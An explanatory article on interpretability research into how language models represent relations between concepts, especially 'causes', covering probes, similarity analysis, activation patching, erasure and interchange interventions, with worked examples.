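# Meta-concepts in neural networks: how models represent relations between concepts, including cause and effect

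## What is a concept about other concepts?

A concept is a category or property that applies to many cases, such as "red", "rain" or "doctor". A meta-concept is a concept of a relation between other concepts. For example, "opposite of" relates hot to cold, "is a kind of" relates sparrow to bird, and "causes" relates rain to wet ground. The meta-concept is distinct from any particular pair it relates. People rely on meta-concepts when they define a word, draw an analogy or explain why something happened.

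Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, produce definitions, analogies and explanations. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, and their builders do not program relations such as "causes" into them. A network could produce many correct answers by storing facts about particular pairs of concepts. It could also represent the relation itself and apply it to pairs that did not appear in its training text. Both can lead to similar outputs, so researchers have examined the numbers inside the network to distinguish them.

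### How a transformer holds a concept

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as a shared channel. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes a result from that vector and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

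Each layer has a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head takes part of the stream at one token and adds a version of it to the stream at another. In "Rain fell all night, so the ground was", information about rain can reach the last position, where the model predicts the next word, only through attention heads. The model therefore needs attention heads to relate any two words in a sentence. Elhage and colleagues developed the framework on toy models with at most two layers. They left out multilayer perceptrons because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

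A concept is usually thought to be a direction in a network's activation space. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has entries, and the further the point lies along the "rain" direction, the more strongly rain is present. The idea owes much to early word vectors, in which king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman, as if one fixed step led from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the idea, on which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, transformers arrange the days of the week around a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that directions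 approximate some features well enough to be useful. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it.

The results that Lee and colleagues compiled include both relations that models represent linearly and relations for which no linear representation was found. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital, but none of the relation between a company and its chief executive. This difference correlated with how often the two terms occur together in text. Results also depend on the test used. GloVe word vectors reportedly got 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Results depend, too, on which feature researchers look for. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a simple classifier did poorly at telling black stones from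 white (62–75%) but reached 99% at telling "my" stones from "your" stones, a distinction that already relates each stone to the player whose turn it is.

Concept directions alone don't explain how a model represents relations. If an activation is just a sum of concept vectors, it records which concepts are present but not how they are arranged. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates this with number sequences, where the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum as those for 2, 7 and 1. This is a serious problem for "causes", because that relation runs only one way. The sum of "rain", "causes" and "wet" is the same whether rain causes wetness or wetness causes rain.

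Their remedy is an older formalism, the tensor product representation, which binds each item (a filler) to the part it plays (a role) before adding:

$$f_{\text{rain}} \otimes r_{\text{cause}} + f_{\text{wet}} \otimes r_{\text{effect}}$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's, which gives a grid. Grids can be added together without losing track of which filler has which role, because multiplying the total by a vector matched only to "cause" gives back "rain". Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It captured over 90% of the variation in the activations of three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and over 60% in three language models. They also fitted it to small networks that copy or reverse strings of numbers. When they replaced those networks' activations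 with the reconstructions, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. This is strong evidence for the small networks but weaker evidence for the language models, because the researchers chose both the roles and the sentence template, and a good part of the variation remains unexplained.

### Rain, wetness and "causes"

Rain is a concept that applies to single cases, such as this shower or last week's storm. Rain and wet ground together are a relation instance, meaning one pair that stands in a relation. The relation here, "causes", is the meta-concept. It isn't specific to weather, since it also holds between fire and smoke. The analogy "rain is to wet as fire is to smoke" connects these two pairs, and it holds because both have the same relation. This makes the analogy a higher-order relation, which is a relation whose terms are themselves relations.

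The topic of causation is easy to mistake for the meta-concept. A chapter on the causes of the First World War uses the word "cause" often, and so does a charity's appeal for a good cause. "It poured all night and the cellar flooded" describes a causal relation without using the word. If an investigator finds a direction along which activations are large for the chapter and the appeal but small for the flooded cellar, that direction tracks a word or a subject, and it would be a mistake to label it "causes". The mistake is easy to make because most of the texts that first come to mind as examples of causation contain the word.

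Psychologists have long distinguished relational concepts from other concepts. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a perceptual concept such as "cup" can apply to one thing, while a relational concept needs at least two. "Same" and "different" are the best-studied relational concepts in animals, and pigeons and bees can learn them. A relation can hold between objects, as when two cups are the same size, or between concepts, as when "red" and "green" both describe an object's colour. In machine learning, *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning* (Han, Mao and colleagues, 2020) uses "metaconcept" in the second sense, to mean "relational concepts about concepts", and builds such relations into a system that answers questions about images.

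Much of the vocabulary of orders comes from *Structure-Mapping* (1983), psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of how people understand analogies. Gentner represented knowledge as predicates. A predicate with one term is an attribute, as in LARGE(x), and a predicate with two or more is a relation, as in COLLIDE(x, y). First-order predicates take objects as their terms, while second-order predicates take propositions. Her example of a second-order predicate is CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], which means that x colliding with y caused y to strike z. A relation's order is one higher than that of its highest-order term, so third-order and higher relations are also possible.

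In this scheme, "causes" has no fixed level. It is first-order when it links the concepts "rain" and "wet", and second-order when it joins two propositions, such as "rain falls on the ground" and "the ground is wet". Gentner stated explicitly that such notation should follow how people construe a situation, and that logic alone does not determine it. For example, the same facts can be written as LARGE(x), an attribute, or as LARGER THAN(x, a typical x), a relation. Similarly, a network's correct answers about large and small things do not show which form it uses, if either.

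Gentner needed higher-order relations to explain why people carry some relations across an analogy and drop others. When told that an atom is like the solar system, people carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet, but not the fact that it is hotter. Both facts compare the same two objects, but only mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Gentner called this preference for interconnected relations systematicity. She noted that it favours causal knowledge without any special rule for causes, because causal knowledge tends to be deeply nested. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, still lists systematicity among the hallmarks of analogical thinking, with "cause" and "implies" as the standard examples of relations that connect other relations. She also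 notes that some psychologists think causal analogies need a process of their own.

Concepts and relations may be harder to separate than the rain example suggests. Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021) argue in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* that relations to other concepts are part of what makes something a concept; "red", for example, gains some of its meaning from being the top lamp of a traffic light. If so, making things wet is plausibly part of the concept "rain". We would then expect traces of wetness in a model's activation for "rain", and they would not be evidence that the model has a separate concept of "causes" that it could also apply to fire.

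### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that a model "represents causation" may mean any of the following.

1. The model behaves as if it knew the relation.
2. An observer can read the relation from the model's activations.
3. The same representation serves for new items and new formats.
4. The model uses that representation to produce its output.

A model that completes "rain makes the ground" with "wet" satisfies the first claim, but it may have memorized only that pair. Gentner's 2025 entry describes a similar dispute. One study found that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems. Another tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on similar problems that were not in their training data and found that both did substantially worse than people. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but recall could still explain a model's success on familiar problems.

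The second claim usually rests on a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from activations. When a probe does well, researchers conclude that the model has learned information relevant to the property, though, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the score also depends on the probe and on the dataset used to train and test it. And information is cheap. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

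$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a variable's value, and the formula measures how much knowing Y reduces the surprise at X. Smoke and fire carry the same amount of information about each other, so the measure alone cannot represent the direction of "causes". It also counts information regardless of whether it is useful. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, which does not help anyone navigate the city.

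*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines the third claim as conceptual invariance, meaning that the representation of a concept such as "antonym" stays the same when low-level features of the input change, such as when an open question becomes multiple choice. For "causes", the same pattern would have to appear for rain and wet ground as for fire and smoke, in both English and French, and with or without the word "because".

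To test whether a model uses the information it carries, experimenters have to interfere with the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes removing a property from the activations and seeing how the predictions change. In activation patching, experimenters copy an activation from one run into another. Yetman includes use in his definition of representation. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that withstands small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He proposes that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary.

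The evidence is against treating the fourth claim in the list as including the third. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that, in four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the attention heads that carry format-independent information about a relation are largely different from the heads that drive the answer when a model infers a task from examples. Evidence for the third claim therefore does not establish the fourth, and a representation that the model demonstrably uses may be tied to one format.

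A very small network can illustrate what it would take to show that a model uses a higher-order relation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four binary inputs. The circuit computes whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two results agree. The last step compares one relation with another, much as the rain-and-fire analogy does. The paper then gives a neural network that implements the circuit. Two of its hidden units compute the difference between the first and second inputs, one in each direction, with negative values set to zero. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs match, so together they represent "the first pair matches". The evidence for this interpretation is that setting these units by hand changes the network's output just as setting the corresponding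 variable changes the circuit's output.

But the same circuit can be described just as faithfully with no single variable that stands for "the second pair matches", a problem Geiger and colleagues discuss at length. Which representations a system contains therefore depends partly on how investigators are allowed to divide it up, and if the rules are loose enough, they can find too many.

### Causal dependence and causal role

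The word "causal" has two meanings in this field. Causal dependence is a relation a model may represent, in which changing one thing would change another, as stopping the rain would leave the ground dry. Causal role is the effect of an internal representation on the model's own output. A representation can involve one without the other. A representation of "Tuesday" can have a causal role, because altering it changes what the model writes, even though its content isn't causal. A model could also contain a readable representation of the fact that rain wets the ground, yet answer the question at hand without using it.

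Published work does not always distinguish the relations a model uses between concepts from the causal relations in the data, though some papers do. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) presents a network that exposes which concepts it uses to predict others, and stresses that the method does not attempt to learn the causal dependencies between those concepts in the data. In a diagram of such a network, an arrow from "rain" to "wet" means that the model uses "rain" to predict "wet". The arrow does not show which causes the other in the world.

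Anyone checking a model before relying on it needs to consider both its concepts and its concepts about other concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) notes that a concept can be active alongside an output without helping to produce it, so an explanation fit for an audit has to isolate each concept's effect. Detecting concepts also doesn't show how the model relates them. For example, an auditor might detect both "approval" and "payment" in the activations of a model that processes invoices. The model may treat payment as depending on approval, or approval as a formality that follows payment, and the list of detected concepts would be the same in either case.

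## What would show that a network represents a relation?

Probes and similarity comparisons test whether a network's activations contain information about a relation, and experiments that alter the activations test whether the network uses that information. Each method can give misleading results, but controls can detect most of the known errors.

### Linear probes and shuffled labels

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

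$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ an offset, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To look for "causes", an experimenter collects activations from sentences that describe a cause and sentences that don't, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, $w$ is a candidate direction for the relation.

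The trouble is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Their remedy was to give every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and to train the same kind of probe on those labels:

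$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing words. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the hidden-layer probe learned the random labels almost as well as the parts of speech, its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

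*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks with random labels because they give a word the same label everywhere, which rewards pure memorization, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Experiments still need a baseline, but these objections suggest that the labels should be shuffled in a way that tests for the particular shortcut the experimenter is worried about.

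*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took this approach with probes that separate activations that led to success from those that did not. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For "causes", the equivalent control is to shuffle labels among sentences with the same wording pattern.

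Researchers still disagree about how flexible a probe should be. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that a linear probe can find only what a network encodes linearly, while a more expressive probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The paper's extreme example is a language model that writes captions from the output of a frozen image network. The language model is technically a probe, but its fluent captions are not evidence that the image network represents grammar.

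Even a selective probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network's activations with a hypothesis without training a classifier. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method for brain recordings, and the same steps work for networks. The experimenter records an activation for each item and builds a matrix of the dissimilarity between every pair of items, often 1 minus the correlation between their activations. The experimenter then builds a second matrix from the hypothesis, with low values for pairs that should be alike, and uses a rank correlation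 to measure how well the two matrices agree.

Take four sentences: "The storm flooded the valley", "The fire blackened the valley", "The storm crossed the valley" and "The fire skirted the valley". Only flooding and blackening are effects on the valley. If a network groups sentences by whether they describe a cause, the two causal sentences should be alike, and so should the other two. If it groups them by subject, storms should go with storms. Suppose the measured dissimilarities are these (the numbers are invented):

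| Pair | Measured | Predicted by "causal or not" | Predicted by "storm or fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flooded, blackened | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| crossed, skirted | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| flooded, crossed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| blackened, skirted | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| blackened, crossed | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| flooded, skirted | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The measured values have ranks 1 to 6. In the causal prediction the two zeros tie at rank 1.5 and the four ones at 4.5. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, $r$ and $s$:

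$$\rho = \frac{\sum (r_i - \bar{r})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum (r_i - \bar{r})^2 \sum (s_i - \bar{s})^2}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.83$$

The same calculation for "storm or fire" gives exactly 0.

A permutation test shows how little a correlation of 0.83 means here. The test shuffles the labels among the sentences many times and recomputes the correlation each time. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used 1,000 shuffles and counted a result as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled results. Four sentences can form two pairs in only three ways, with correlations of 0.83, 0 and −0.83. Chance alone would produce the highest of these a third of the time, so no result from four sentences could pass the 95% threshold. Eight sentences can form two groups of four in 35 ways, so a perfect result could have a p-value of 1 in 35,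 or about 0.03.

RSA also picks up similarities among the inputs themselves. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) warns that two networks with random weights can look alike merely because both received the same images, some of which resemble each other. For sentences, the experimenter needs competing matrices based on shared words, topic and length, as with "storm or fire" above.

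Low scores are hard to interpret too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that representations that serve a task equally well can have different similarity matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in simple linear networks, RSA reliably tracks function only where constraints on the network force a single matrix. A feature that takes up much of an activation can also mask one that matters more to the task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same complex function appeared less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features. RSA is therefore better for testing whether a pattern stays similar across formats, which is how researchers find concept vectors,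 than for determining what a network computes.

### Patching and erasing

Activation patching starts from two prompts that call for different answers. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt $a$ and on an altered prompt $a'$, then runs it on $a$ again while overwriting one component's activation with its value from the altered run. The resulting change in output is the indirect effect through that component:

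$$\text{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$M$ is the component, and $Y$ measures the output, for instance as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. This version of patching is called noising. Denoising does the reverse, restoring one clean activation in the altered run to measure how far the output moves back toward the right answer.

The two versions measure different things. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising adds to the denoising effect an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the network is doing:

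$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, and $Y$ is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing because the other still produces the right answer, so noising gives an effect of 0. Restoring one head in the altered run restores the right answer, so denoising gives an effect of 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both heads, noising gives 1, denoising gives 0, and the interaction is +1. GPT-2 has backup heads, as in the first case, and patching one head at a time tends to miss them.

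Closely matched prompts reduce the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (correlation 0.996) on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts, and it fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10 in larger versions of GPT-2.

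Erasing tests whether a model needs a piece of information. Given a probe direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$$

A drop in task accuracy after erasing the direction a probe reads does not show that the model needed the information the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why. Suppose an activation stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. Performance collapses if later layers read the first copy and is unchanged if they read the second, even though the activation still contains $y$ in both cases.

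The same thing happened in trained networks. After Jiang erased the probe's direction, a fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked, for example 0.988 against 0.987 in a network that tracked whether a string held an odd number of ones. His alternative is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. This procedure reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, while removing random directions reduced it by under 3%. The method still misses anything that a network encodes nonlinearly.

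### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a hypothesis about what an activation stands for. In the example of Geiger and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at $L$, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If $L$ holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, the hypothesis predicts

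$$N^{L \leftarrow (x', y', z')}(x, y, z) = x' + y' + z$$

where the left side is the network's output after the swap. If the equation holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching test succeeds for the location that stores $z$, then the simple two-step procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing either has the same effect.

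The test has to cover every pair of inputs because a single swap can fit more than one hypothesis. The swap above also gives 12 if $L$ holds $y + z$, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. If the activation comes from (4, 5, 9) instead, the output should still be 12 if $L$ holds $x + y$, but 15 if it holds $y + z$.

The paper's main experiment is closer to meta-concepts, because the variables in its hypothesis are relations between phrases. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the hypothesised procedure builds the answer from the relations between matching phrases. A version of the language model BERT, which got 88% of the hardest test right, partly followed this procedure, while a simpler network that got 46% showed no sign of it.

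Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently expressive mapping between variables and activations can align any network with any algorithm. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence when the experimenter has kept the mapping simple and fixed it in advance.

### A test for "A causes B"

A single experiment can combine these methods. It could use two invented machine parts, a fep and a dob, that appear in no training text. A prompt might read: "The fep turns the dob. Someone removes the fep. Does the other part stop?" The correct answer is yes, but it changes to no if the dob turns the fep instead.

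The prompts vary in four ways: which part is the cause, whether the text mentions the cause first ("The fep turns the dob") or second ("The dob turns because of the fep"), which part someone removes, and whether the question is "Does the other part stop?" or "Does the other part keep turning?" That makes 16 prompts for each pair of parts. A model that always answers yes gets half of them right, and so does a model that treats the first part it reads as the cause.

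The hypothesis is that the model first determines whether the removed part is the cause or the effect, and then combines this with the question. A test should examine the activation at the end of the second sentence, before the question appears. Chatbot-style models pass information only forwards, so this activation cannot depend on which question follows and cannot simply contain the answer "yes" or "no".

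1. Check that the model answers well above 50%. Otherwise there is no behaviour to explain.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the removed part's role. Test it on new parts and new wordings, such as "Because the fep turns, so does the dob", and compare it with probes trained on labels shuffled within each wording.
3. Run RSA with a matrix that predicts similarity by role, alongside rival matrices for the part's name, its order of mention and the wording.
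4. Erase the role until fresh probes fail, and compare the damage with that from random directions. The model should lose the ability to answer the main question but still be able to answer "Which part did someone remove?"
5. Swap the activation between "The fep turns the dob" and "The fep turns because of the dob", with the fep removed in both. The answer to "Does the other part stop?" should change from yes to no, and the answer to "Does the other part keep turning?" from no to yes. An activation that merely favoured "no" would fail the second test. Swapping between two prompts with the same role but a different order of mention should change nothing.

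If the swap in step 5 has no effect, the model might still represent the role. It could recompute the role from the first sentence after reading the question, so the experimenter has to try other positions and layers. Even if the swap works, the activation might represent "the other part will stop" instead of "cause". Testing the same probe and swaps on rain and wet ground, where nothing stops, would help distinguish the two.

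Invented parts cannot cover everything that people mean by "causes", so the design also needs ordinary sentences. For these, each rival explanation calls for its own minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ as little as possible:

| Rival explanation | Minimal pair | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| The word "because" | "The storm flooded the valley." / "The storm crossed the valley." | Neither sentence contains the word, but only the first describes a cause. |
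| Order of mention | "The path is wet because it rained." / "Because it rained, the path is wet." | The order changes, but rain is the cause in both. |
| Order in time | "The ice melted after the heater came on." / "The ice melted after the radio came on." | The order in time is the same, but only the heater melts ice. |
| Mere association | "Lowering the air pressure can bring a storm." / "Lowering the barometer needle can bring a storm." | Both things go with storms, but moving the needle does nothing to the weather. |
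| Familiar pairs | "The fep turns the dob." / "The dob turns the fep." | The model can't have memorized either pair, so only the sentence gives the direction. |

No single row is enough to show that a model represents "causes". A model could get the heater example right by memorizing that heaters melt ice, and the fep example changes the order of mention along with the direction. A representation of "causes" should behave correctly on all five rows, across many sentences of each kind.

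### Objections and replies

A probe may read something that the model does not use, and one study suggests this can be the case for most of training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested eight training checkpoints of each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model (AUROC of at least 0.990). The models' own outputs caught up much later. In the largest model, the output's AUROC began at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made answers worse in four, all early in training, and better in one.

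The evidence for a gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs is stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that representations become readable "before they become causal". The probe's direction never reliably became causal, with only one isolated success in 48, perhaps because the models used a different direction for the same variable, as Jiang's example of the two copies would suggest. A probe that succeeds after less than 1% of training may also be reading a superficial feature of the prompts. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

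Interventions may also change more than the experimenter intended. In "The key to the cabinets is", for example, changing whether the model treats "key" as plural should not affect its information about "cabinets". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an intervention on completeness, whether the intended property changed, and selectivity, whether unrelated properties survived. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense.) In the design above, the question about which part someone removed checks whether unrelated information survived.

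Altered activations can also be unlike any that the network normally produces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that this can happen when experimenters replace an activation with zeros or noise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. An unnatural activation may produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never otherwise uses.

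Liu and Chen measured how easily an intervention can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden routes in four pretrained models. These were inactive on every normal test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it produces the expected answer. On a pronoun task, when the planted routes were of the kinds that push neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the method's successes ran mainly through them. Measuring how far the altered activation was from its nearest natural neighbours didn't help, because the false successes were often closer than the real ones. It worked much better to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same, although this test became unreliable when the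 planted route kept every neuron in range.

Planted routes show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers had deliberately kept the search from using the directions that carried the real signal. Plain patching between closely matched prompts is therefore safer than intervening along a direction trained to give the expected answer.

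A different objection is that one behaviour may have several explanations. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task without the rest of the network. They searched GPT-2 for a second circuit that could complete sentences like "After Anna and Ben came in, Ben gave the book to", penalizing overlap with the first. Both circuits got every test sentence right. Each used under 4% of the available connections, and only 4.1% of the connections used by either circuit were in both. The researchers argue that neither circuit is a backup that switches on after damage, since each supports the task independently. However, they tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which is far from how the intact model runs.

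Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between conditions preserved the behaviour. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that had learned two separate rules. The results show that different wiring can carry out the same computation, but they do not refute Chen and colleagues, who searched for circuits with as little in common as possible. Finding a second circuit for "causes" would therefore refute a claim to have found *the* causation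 heads, but not necessarily a claim that the model computes a role and uses it.

Finally, a feature labelled "reasoning" may only be responding to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each of the features that looked most specific to reasoning, the researchers inserted the tokens most associated with it into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. A supposed "causes" feature should be tested the same way, by inserting "because" and "therefore" into text that makes no causal claims, such as a shopping list.

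Labels on attention heads can be just as unreliable. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) switched off heads that had become active after training on reasoning. On a 2024 mathematics contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem in 30, while a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Switching off heads linked to trivia questions reduced the smaller model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks, but again raised the larger model's contest score. Without the comparison with trivia heads, the smaller model's drop could have been mistaken for confirmation that its "reasoning heads" are responsible for its reasoning.

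## Are relations stored as maps from one concept to another?

The simplest way for a network to store a relation would be a single rule that turns the vector for the first term (the subject) into the vector for the second (the object). If the same rule worked for pairs not used to find it, it would be a candidate for the meta-concept. Researchers have found such rules for many relations in language models, but later work suggests that most of them extract information already in the subject's vector.

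### Offsets and matrices

The idea has two classic forms, which Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, call additive and multiplicative. In the additive form, a relation is a fixed vector, or offset, added to the subject: $o = s + r$. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made this form famous in 2013 with word vectors. In the multiplicative form, which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001, a relation is a matrix that multiplies the subject: $o = Ws$.

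An exact offset can't send two different subjects to the same object. Suppose that Paris is (1, 2), Lyon is (3, 2) and France is (0, 2). The offset from Paris to France is (−1, 0), but adding it to Lyon gives (2, 2), which is not France. No other offset helps, because if Paris + $r$ and Lyon + $r$ were the same point, Paris and Lyon would be too. A matrix can do it by erasing the number that distinguishes the two cities:

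$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The same matrix sends Berlin, at (1, 5), to Germany, at (0, 5). In this example, each city's vector already contains its country as the second number, and the matrix only sets the first number to zero.

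An inexact offset can still be useful. The point (2, 2) is closer to France than to Germany, so a program that picks the nearest country correctly matches Lyon to France.

Neither form fits a relation that gives one subject several objects. A banana can be green or yellow, but a rule that maps one vector to one vector always gives the same output for "banana". If green is (2, 0) and yellow is (0, 2), a compromise at (1, 1) is neither. Language models can partly get around this, because the last layer turns a single vector into a probability for every token, and one vector can make both "green" and "yellow" likely. A test that counts only the top answer would not show that both are likely.

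### Deriving a map from a language model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a language model's own computation behaves like multiplying by a matrix and adding an offset, which they call a linear relational embedding. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an early or middle layer, and $o$ is the activation at the end of the prompt in the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model's computation between them is a function, $o = F(s)$.

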